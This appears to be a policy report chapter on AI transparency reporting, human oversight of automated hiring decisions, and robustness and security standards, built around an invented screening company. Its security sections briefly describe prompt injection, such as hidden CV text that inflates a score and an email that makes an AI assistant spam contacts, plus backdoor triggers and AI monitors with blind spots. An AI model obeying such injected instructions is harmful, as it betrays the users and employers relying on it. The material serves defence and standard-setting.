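The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, and some of the changes match those recommendations. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now concentrate on the questions relevant to their role (OECD, 2026). Several questions combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The questionnaire also has new questions on AI agents, but the OECD still doesn't verify the answers.

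By late November, the OECD register listed 35 reports for 2026. The OECD published 31 of them on 2 October and four in November. The reporting companies include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Ten of the 35 reports come from France, which had none in the first round and hosted this year's launch as G7 president. Many of the newcomers are small firms, in line with the OECD's aim of making the form easier for them.

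At least 15 of the 25 first-round organisations have reported again. AI21 Labs, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank have not reported since spring 2025. The OECD also named about 55 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them were on the register six months later. Mistral AI and SoftBank are among those missing. They may still report before 15 January 2027, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* gives as the cut-off for its next full analysis.

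The first detailed results concern agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch build or deploy them, and that 20 of these 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole arrangement, including the agent's tools, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. This matters because an agent's risks often come from its connections. If Larkmoor gave a recruiting agent access to its email account, tests of the language model alone would not show whether the agent could send one applicant's details to another.

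These counts of what organisations say they do are the main gain from version 2.0. Readers of the first-round reports would have had to extract such figures from prose by hand. Because the organisations reported voluntarily, the share among all companies that use agents is probably lower.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities take a different approach and give companies a score. Their index covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The newest edition is from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

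- 34 "upstream" indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy.
- 30 "model" indicators concern its properties, abilities, risks and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators concern its use, the company's rules for users, and monitoring after release.

The team asked 23 companies to submit a report on all 100 indicators, and seven did. It chose six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and gathered their public information itself with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Every company could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

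The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, and Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. On average, companies earned 27% of the upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. This omission is serious because a model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

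| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Companies that submitted reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | None; the team used public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 of 19 asked |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 of 23 asked |

Some companies became more secretive between the two editions. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. But the fall from 58 to 41 also reflects changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* highlights Meta's drop from 60 to 31, which is partly due to the changed indicators. The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change in method, because companies could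 for the first time earn points by sending the team information they had never published.

Enterprise suppliers did best in the index, which seems to contradict the OECD's finding that such firms disclose mainly by contract. Selective participation may explain the discrepancy. All four enterprise-focused companies in the index (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) had volunteered a report, while another company declined because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business supplier, and received no score. The index is therefore better evidence about the 13 companies than about business suppliers in general.

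The index also gives credit for disclosure whatever its content, so a developer earns the same point for publishing alarming risk-test results as for publishing reassuring ones. Larkmoor could use the index to find a supplier that discloses information, but it would have to read the disclosures before choosing a model. The scores are for models that were their developers' flagships in May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

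### Should anyone score the Hiroshima reports?

Participants in the Hiroshima framework firmly oppose a similar ranking of their reports. Researchers from the University of Tokyo, who had interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations, presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Several people there objected that simple rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for looking good, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Others feared that companies would rank lower for reporting honestly. If Larkmoor reported that its software wrongly rejects 7% of qualified applicants in one group, it might rank below a competitor that had never run the test.

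On the other side, Bogen and colleagues point out that when reports can't be compared, outsiders find it hard to tell which companies have the stronger practices, so those companies gain little reputation from reporting. They add that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. The objections to scoring come from the organisations that would be scored, which is a reason to treat them with some caution.

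The transparency index's results partly support each side. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators to be scored, which is strong evidence that scoring can lead companies to disclose more. A year later, the share of companies willing to submit a report had fallen from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stricter indicators and a longer list of invited companies may account for some of that fall, and one company said its staff were too busy.

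A total score is also the least useful way to compare companies. An employer choosing between Larkmoor and a competitor needs to know whether each has tested for bias, on how many people and with what result. It gains little from learning that one scored 62 and the other 57. The OECD could publish these answers side by side, and the tick-boxes in version 2.0 are a step towards that. To encourage honest reporting, it could show "not tested" as a separate answer, so that companies with no result to report would look worse than those with an imperfect one.

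### Why disclosure can fail

A company can answer every question and still tell its readers almost nothing. "We regularly test our software for bias" could describe one small test a year. "We tested it on 20,000 qualified applicants, and it wrongly rejected 6% of group A and 7% of group B" includes figures that an employer can compare and a regulator can check. But the second answer is riskier for Larkmoor because a lawyer could quote it in a discrimination case, so the vague answer is safer unless a customer or a law insists on figures.

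Precise answers may also be wrong, and few readers can check them. The OECD leaves each reporting organisation responsible for the accuracy of its answers, and the Stanford researchers score what a company says without inspecting its records. Developers who publish test results often leave out the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. An auditor could check a sample of the claims, as financial auditors do, but this would raise costs for small firms, which already struggle to complete the questionnaire.

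Other reports fail because they have no particular reader. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first decide who will use a report and for what decision. Investors want to know about risks to the business, governments about effects on society, and researchers about safety methods. A benchmark result that helps an engineer may be no use to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope advises it, so both have a stake in the approach. Their point is still sound, and it applies even more to people with no expertise or time, such as a rejected applicant who will not read a 60-page report to find the paragraph that concerns her. One outside project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has turned developers' model cards into trading cards so that people can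 compare them.

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to transparency because some of it is justified. A developer that published every detail of its tests for help with biological weapons could help an attacker. If Larkmoor revealed exactly which phrases raise a score, applicants would add them to their CVs and the ranking would become less accurate. Secrecy for commercial reasons is less clearly justified. Training data is valuable, but it can also lead to lawsuits. Anthropic settled a copyright case over its data for $1.5 billion. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that calls its data sources a trade secret is protecting an advantage, hiding a liability, or both.

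A partial answer is to give a public authority access to information that the public cannot see. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, developers publish how they manage serious risks, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. According to the study, California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and must decide how detailed the published documents have to be.

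## Human oversight: what is required and how well it works

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Transparency is of little use to a rejected applicant unless someone can change the decision, so most frameworks call for both transparency and oversight. They describe what an overseer should be able to do, but the main ones do not specify what share of errors the overseer must catch. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from AI, and a reviewer can also add errors by overturning correct decisions.

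### Forms of oversight

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each decision (human in the loop), by monitoring the system with the power to intervene (human on the loop), or by controlling whether and where an organisation uses it (human in command). The examples below concern an employer that uses software from Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
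|---|---|---|
| In the loop: approves each decision before it takes effect | A recruiter confirms every rejection | Slow, and approval can become a habit |
| On the loop: watches the system and can step in | A manager follows the daily rejection rates and can pause the software | Some harm happens before anyone notices |
| In command: decides on the system's use and limits | The head of personnel keeps the software out of apprenticeship schemes | Far removed from individual cases |

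Monitoring counts as oversight only if the person monitoring has a "practical ability to intervene", in the words of *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the US bank supervisor's framework by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A manager who only receives weekly rejection rates does not meet this standard, because the report arrives after the rejections have been made.

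Many organisations combine these forms of oversight, and writers do not always use the same names for them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting, calls its third category "human out of the loop", meaning that the system acts alone. The governments that called for "human control" of AI in November did not say which form they meant.

### Principles and international standards

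The OECD principles call for human oversight and the ability to override a system, but let each organisation choose what form these take.

Guidance attached to ISO/IEC 42001 suggests human reviewers with the authority to override a system's decisions. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers controllability, including whether an operator can tell what state a system is in, how control passes from the system to a person, and what the handover requires. The handover matters most in fast physical systems. A driver who takes over from an automated car needs several seconds to understand the road, so a handover one second before a crash is too late for her to take effective control. SC 42, the international subcommittee for AI, has also worked on ISO/IEC 42105, a guidance document on human oversight.

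### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is the most detailed legal requirement. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning;
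- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

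Larkmoor would therefore have to build an override into its software and explain the scores well enough for recruiters to interpret them. The employer would have to train the recruiters and let them use the override. If they never used it, neither company would automatically be in breach of the act, though a regulator might ask why. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, according to the blog post *Two Regulators Blinked. The Agent Fleet Did Not*.

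EU data protection law already limits decisions that software makes alone. In a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If an employer's recruiters simply confirm Larkmoor's ranking, their signature may not take the decision outside that law.

### The US bank supervisor's framework

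The OCC issued its framework for bank examiners on 4 November 2026. It is most relevant to generative AI and agents, because the agency's separate guidance on model risk covers other kinds of AI. The framework lists human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls under two of its six "pillars": Control, where they help to prevent unsafe actions, and Oversight, where they help to establish who monitors a system and who answers for it. The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and notes that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" it.

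The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank may classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how far the bank lets it act on its own ("transfer of agency"), and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists more specific factors, including whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are and what permissions the system has. An agent that can refuse loans or freeze accounts would rank high by these criteria and might need a person to approve each action.

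If oversight counts toward the classification, a bank could argue for a lower tier by assigning a reviewer to its loan agent, even if he approved 500 refusals a day without reading them. To judge whether the lower tier was justified, an examiner would have to find out how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent and how often he is right.

The framework is not binding, and much of its wording is tentative. For example, the strength of a bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences of failure.

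### Conditions for effective oversight

To correct a mistake, a reviewer has to notice it, be able to change the decision and be willing to do so. This takes five things:

- **Information.** She needs evidence other than the AI's own output. A recruiter who sees only a score of 58 has nothing to compare it with.
- **Competence.** She must know the job well enough to judge the evidence, and know where the system tends to fail.
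- **Time.** At 20 seconds per CV, she can check little more than whether the score looks odd.
- **Authority.** She must be able to reverse the decision without asking a manager who is reluctant to agree.
- **An incentive to disagree.** She must not be worse off for overriding the system when she has good reason to.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a similar list of conditions: the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions.

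Employers probably neglect recruiters' incentives the most. If a recruiter overrides the software's rejection of an applicant who then does badly at interview, her colleagues can see the mistake, but nobody finds out if she accepts a wrongful rejection. Agreeing with the software is therefore safer for her, even when she has doubts.

Strength in one condition does not make up for weakness in another. More training, for example, would help little if the recruiter had no time to use it. If each of the five conditions held in 80% of the cases where the software is wrong, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 33% of those cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

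### A worked example: 1,000 reviewed decisions

Suppose Larkmoor's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Suppose also that a recruiter reviews all 1,000, catching 40% of the errors but overturning 2% of the correct decisions.

| | Decisions | Overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software was wrong | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Software was right | 950 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 49 |

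The review removes 20 errors and adds 19, so the total falls by one, to 49. At three minutes per decision, this takes 50 hours of paid work. The employer's records would show 39 overrides, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of effective oversight.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct decisions she overturns. With an error rate of 5%, *c* must be more than 19 times *f*. The recruiter's *c* is 20 times her *f*, so her review reduces errors only slightly. If the error rate fell to 1%, *c* would have to be more than 99 times *f*, and the same recruiter would add more errors than she removed. If the error rate were 20%, she would remove 80 errors and add 16. Reviewing every decision is therefore most useful when the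 software is weak, but perhaps employers should not use such software at all.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. If the review corrected 20 wrongful rejections but led to 19 unnecessary interviews, it would be worthwhile, because giving 20 qualified people a chance matters more than avoiding 19 interviews. Before introducing a review, an employer should decide which kind of error it most wants to prevent.

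### What experiments have found

In one of the largest experiments with professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied about 1,400 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Participants chose whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. They were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

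Participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. But the EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, wrote in an earlier summary (2024) that participants "largely ignored" them. Both descriptions could be right, because someone who never looked at the recommendations would still agree with many of them, by chance or because the better applicant was obvious. Participants may therefore have failed to correct the biased system more because of their own biases than because they trusted it blindly.

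Other hiring experiments have found a stronger influence. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs alongside simulated AI models, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. Without AI, or with an unbiased model, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. With a biased model, they favoured the same group as the model up to 90% of the time.

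Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked 294 people to make 60 simulated hiring decisions, with a biased AI advising them only in the middle part. When the applicants were similarly qualified, participants followed the AI 70% of the time, and only eight people noticed that it favoured one gender. When they later decided alone, those who had seen no explanations continued to favour the same gender as the AI, while those who had seen explanations of how a different profile would have changed the recommendation favoured the other gender.

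A better AI system can make the people using it less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess CVs with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that experienced recruiters gained from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with the stronger AI. An employer that buys more accurate software may therefore need to do more to keep its reviewers alert.

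Some of these effects may be weaker at work than in a laboratory. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice properly, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly.

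Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

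Most experiments last about an hour, but behaviour can change over months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky judges, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. A test soon after launch would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do best where people were more accurate than the AI, and worst where the AI was more accurate. Human review therefore can't be expected to improve every system, which agrees with the calculation above. Many experiments used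 much weaker AI than is available now, so review may add even less accuracy on tasks where AI has since overtaken people.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

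The argument applies to companies too. An employer might refuse to buy software from Larkmoor that wrongly rejects 9% of qualified applicants in one group. If Larkmoor's salesman replied that a recruiter always makes the final decision, the employer might buy it anyway, even though nobody had measured how many of those rejections a recruiter would reverse. If an applicant later complained, Larkmoor could blame the recruiter, who had 20 seconds to read the CV.

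Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency could adopt it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, similarly proposes testing human oversight under the AI Act and not relying on it if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

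The strongest evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff in Pennsylvania who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some incorrect risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They could read the details of each report and earlier records, and had the authority to disagree with the software. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine calls for mandatory tests and acknowledges other successes, such as drivers who took over when an automated car got into danger.

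These cases show that oversight can work, but they also support Green's demand for evidence in each new setting. A human reviewer who does not improve overall accuracy may still be worth keeping, because a rejected applicant can give a person facts that the software never had, such as the reason for a gap in her CV. This supports having a good appeals process rather than having a human approve every decision in advance.

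### Designs that help

A simple improvement is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 participants who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. In some versions they had to decide for themselves first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the AI's advice, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. Larkmoor could hide its score until the recruiter had entered her own, but customers who bought the software to save time might switch the feature off.

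Explanations have mixed results. The experiment described in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found in experiments with 731 people that explanations helped when they made it much easier to check the answer. For example, a recruiter can check "low score because of a three-year gap" by looking at the dates, but a chart of 40 weighted factors does not make the score much easier to check.

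*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. It measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That figure needs to be read alongside accuracy, because agreeing with a correct recommendation is not a bias.

Employers can also direct reviewers to the cases where they are most useful. A lending study by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found human judgement particularly important in ambiguous cases. Suppose that 200 of Larkmoor's 1,000 decisions are close to the pass mark, and that these contain 35 of the 50 errors. If the recruiter spent her 50 hours only on these, she would have 15 minutes for each instead of three. Assume that she now catches 60% of the 35 errors, or 21, and still overturns 2% of the 165 correct decisions,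 or about three. The total would fall from 50 errors to 32, compared with 49 when she reviewed everything. Nobody would check the other 15 errors, where scores were far from the pass mark, so the employer should also review a random sample of those decisions.

An employer can measure how many errors a reviewer actually catches by planting known errors in the AI system's output. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to disagree with the system, because a recruiter who approves everything will fail the test.

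None of these measures corrects bias in the AI system itself. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) favours going beyond human checks. The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports this approach, since a fairer system reduced gender bias when human review alone did not.

### When agents act faster than people can review

People cannot practically approve every action when an AI agent takes thousands a day. Suppose Larkmoor sold a recruiting agent that took 10,000 actions a day to search for candidates, send messages and book interviews. Reviewing every action for 30 seconds would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If 1% of the actions were wrong and one person checked a random 200, she would expect to see two of the day's 100 errors.

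A stop button is also less useful at that speed. If someone takes a minute to notice a problem and press the button, an agent that takes five actions a second will have completed 300. Morrison Foerster notes that the speed and opacity of these systems can also make it harder for a bank to detect that it has broken a rule.

Before an agent starts, companies can limit which data and accounts it can reach, cap how much it can spend or send, and set it to pause automatically when something unusual happens. For more autonomous uses, the OCC framework suggests that banks document and test how they would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent and recover. Many developers also use a second AI system to monitor the first and pass suspicious actions to a person. Current monitors miss some problems, and two systems built on the same model may share blind spots.

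People can then concentrate on actions that are hard to undo. If 2% of the recruiting agent's actions were final, such as rejecting an applicant or making an offer, there would be 200 a day, and one reviewer could spend two minutes on each. But these actions are hard to identify in advance. A search that leaves out people with career breaks would look harmless and reversible, but the reviewer would never see the people it missed.

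## Robustness and security: requirements and tests

Human reviewers miss many of an AI system's errors, so it matters how many the system makes. Standards distinguish between accuracy, robustness and security. Accuracy is how often a system gives the right output under ordinary conditions, robustness is its ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change, and security is its ability to withstand deliberate attacks. Standards now describe how to test all three, but they mostly let the company that runs the test decide what counts as passing.

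### From principle to test

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Software from Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, might score tidy CVs correctly but misread those with two columns. It might also give a top score to any CV that contains "this candidate is an excellent match" in white text on a white background.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
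| Principle (OECD) | Work properly in normal use | Work properly in adverse conditions | Pose no unreasonable risk under misuse |
| Requirement (AI Act, Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions for use | Cope as far as possible with errors and faults | Resist outsiders who try to change how the system behaves |
| Test at Larkmoor | Compare results with recruiters' judgement on ordinary CVs | Repeat with typing errors and unusual layouts | Have testers try to raise a weak CV's score |

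Turning the requirement into a test is the hardest step, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls only for an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity. Someone still has to choose the test conditions, the measure and the pass threshold.

Robustness and security overlap in one important case, adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a large error. ISO and IEC treat resistance to such inputs as part of robustness, while the AI Act treats it as cybersecurity. Larkmoor should decide whether its engineers or its security staff will test for this resistance. Otherwise, each team may leave the testing to the other.

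The two properties also need different tests, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one altered CV in 10,000 fools the software. Random testing would measure its robustness as 99.99%, but an attacker who could try 50,000 alterations would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO/IEC 24029 covers neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, so a company following the workflow in part 1 first sets a narrower goal by stating which kinds of robustness it needs and how it will measure them. It then plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goal. If not, the company returns to whichever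 step was at fault.

Part 1 describes three kinds of test:

- Statistical methods measure performance on a set of cases. Larkmoor could add typing errors to 1,000 CVs and count the wrong results, but the figure would apply only to CVs like those in the test.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input within a defined range. An example would be that moving an employment date by up to a month never changes a score by more than one point. Engineers have to define the range and the expected behaviour exactly, and such proofs are rarely practical for very large models.
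- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Larkmoor might let three employers try the software for a month. A trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but another team may not be able to reproduce the result.

Each method covers only some aspects of robustness, so evaluators usually combine them.

Part 1 is a technical report without requirements. ISO/IEC published part 2, on formal methods, in 2023. According to ISO/IEC, part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, and voting on it closed in April 2026.

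The draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), distinguishes conditions inside a system's intended domain from those outside it. For software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside. A company may test a system outside its domain in order to warn users.

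Under the draft, the company must describe the domain and justify its threshold. It must set the threshold before the test, for the same reason it should fix its risk criteria in advance. It must test each kind of disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, since software that copes with typing errors and odd layouts separately may fail when a CV has both. After release, the company must repeat the assessment on fresh data, more often for riskier uses. If the system keeps learning, the company must test it on old data as well as new, to show whether it has lost any abilities.

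### A worked test: 1,000 altered CVs

In an example with invented figures, Larkmoor's software sorts CVs into "qualified" and "not qualified" and gets 95% of ordinary ones right. Engineers then alter 1,000 CVs in ways that should not affect the answer. The software gets 810 of them right, or 81%, a drop of 14 percentage points.

Another 1,000 CVs with the same kinds of alteration would give a slightly different score. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4 points, so the interval runs from 78.6% to 83.4%. If the pass mark were 80%, the software would pass even though its true rate could easily be below that. Larkmoor would need about 5,900 altered CVs to narrow the margin to one point.

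The interval covers only the effect of chance. It assumes that every test uses the same mix of alterations, and a different mix can change the score much more:

| Alteration | Share correct | CVs in the original test | CVs in an easier test | CVs in a harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 94% | 500 | 800 | 200 |
| Unusual layout | 78% | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Machine translation | 53% | 200 | 100 | 500 |
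| Overall score | | 81% | 88% | 69% |

The software is the same in all three tests, but its results on the easier and harder ones fall far outside the interval. A pass mark of 80% therefore means little unless the standard also specifies which alterations to use and the share of each. A separate mark for each type of alteration would be more informative. For example, an employer in Singapore that receives many translated CVs needs to know about the 53%, which the overall score doesn't show. For security, the weakest result matters more than the average, because an attacker would use whichever alteration worked best.

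Larkmoor could also raise its score by training the software on the typing errors that appear in the test. The draft of part 3 therefore recommends keeping test data independent of training data as far as practical.

### What the security standards require

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, has issued the most general of the three main documents on AI security. This security baseline began as a technical specification in 2025 and is now a European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover five stages of a system's life, from design to disposal, and contain requirements that an assessor can check. For example, companies must keep track of their models, data and prompts, secure their supply chains, test systems before release and monitor them in use. A major update counts as a new version and needs new security tests. The baseline is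 not limited to high-risk systems, and it is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, is the newest of the three and came out on 14 October 2026. It offers guidance to any organisation that develops or uses AI, so Larkmoor could not obtain a certificate against it. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide by the consultancy ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on how each one works, what damage it could do, and how to detect and limit it. The guide criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents, such as bugs and power failures, and threats from an organisation's own staff. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard on information security, should have controls for many of these.

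The third document, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC are writing it to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so it is likely to matter most for Larkmoor's legal position. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* deals with five problems:

- tampering with training data;
- tampering with a model or its ready-made parts;
- inputs designed to cause mistakes;
- theft of confidential information, including the model itself;
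- flaws in the model's design.

For each problem, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Providers must also test their systems and document the results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical file. The draft does not cover ordinary computer security, such as protecting servers.

The draft promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is good enough, but its section on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long. That leaves little room for pass marks covering different attacks and systems, so providers will probably have to set most of them themselves.

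National standards bodies began their formal review of prEN 18282 in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. CEN and CENELEC forecast publication in January 2027. Even then, the standard would create a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cited it.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

Companies can compare security tests only if they use the same names for the same attacks. NIST supplies these names in a taxonomy, and on 9 November it published a draft of the next edition, Special Publication 2400-102, with comments due by 18 December. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026). Knowledge matters because an attacker with a copy of Larkmoor's model could search it directly for weaknesses, while an ordinary applicant could only submit CVs and see the results.

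Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the previous edition, divided attacks into five broad categories:

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Example at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The system slows down or stops working | Text in a CV sets the model an endless task |
| Integrity | The system gives wrong or manipulated outputs | Hidden text raises a weak applicant's score |
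| Privacy | The system reveals confidential information | Someone extracts other applicants' details |
| Misuse | A user gets round a generative model's restrictions | A user turns the CV assistant to writing scam emails |
| Supply chain | Tampering reaches the system through a supplier | The purchased language model contains a hidden trigger |

One technique can belong to several categories. Indirect prompt injection, such as hiding instructions in a CV, appears under availability, integrity and privacy, with the same code, NISTAML.015, each time. An employer could put that code in a contract so that Larkmoor would know which attack to test for.

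The 2025 edition had less than a page on the security of agents, although it described several attacks that apply to them. The new draft focuses on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The change reflects how much more an attacker can gain from a system that acts. Hidden text that deceives a chatbot usually leads to a bad answer, but Vassilev and colleagues describe a malicious email that instructs an AI email assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contacts.

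The taxonomy helps companies check whether they have overlooked a type of attack. It is not a test, and the 2025 edition, by design, does not recommend how much risk to accept.

### Why tests for classifiers transfer poorly

Most of the methods in ISO/IEC 24029 suit classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. For example, a tester can alter a CV, run the screening software again and see whether "qualified" has become "not qualified". General-purpose models are harder to test this way.

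A generative AI model can give more than one correct output for the same input. If it summarises the same CV twice in different words, both summaries may be right, so a test that requires identical output could wrongly report a failure. A person or another AI model has to judge whether the meaning has changed, and either can make mistakes.

A small change to a text is hard to define. Slight noise in a photograph leaves its subject the same, but adding "not" to "I am qualified to practise" reverses the meaning. Altered texts used as test data therefore need more checking by people than altered images do.

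Part 3 of the series requires a description of the system's intended domain. Larkmoor can describe the CVs its software should handle. The developer of the underlying language model can't do the same, because customers use the model for everything from legal research to homework, and any sample of cases will leave out most of those uses.

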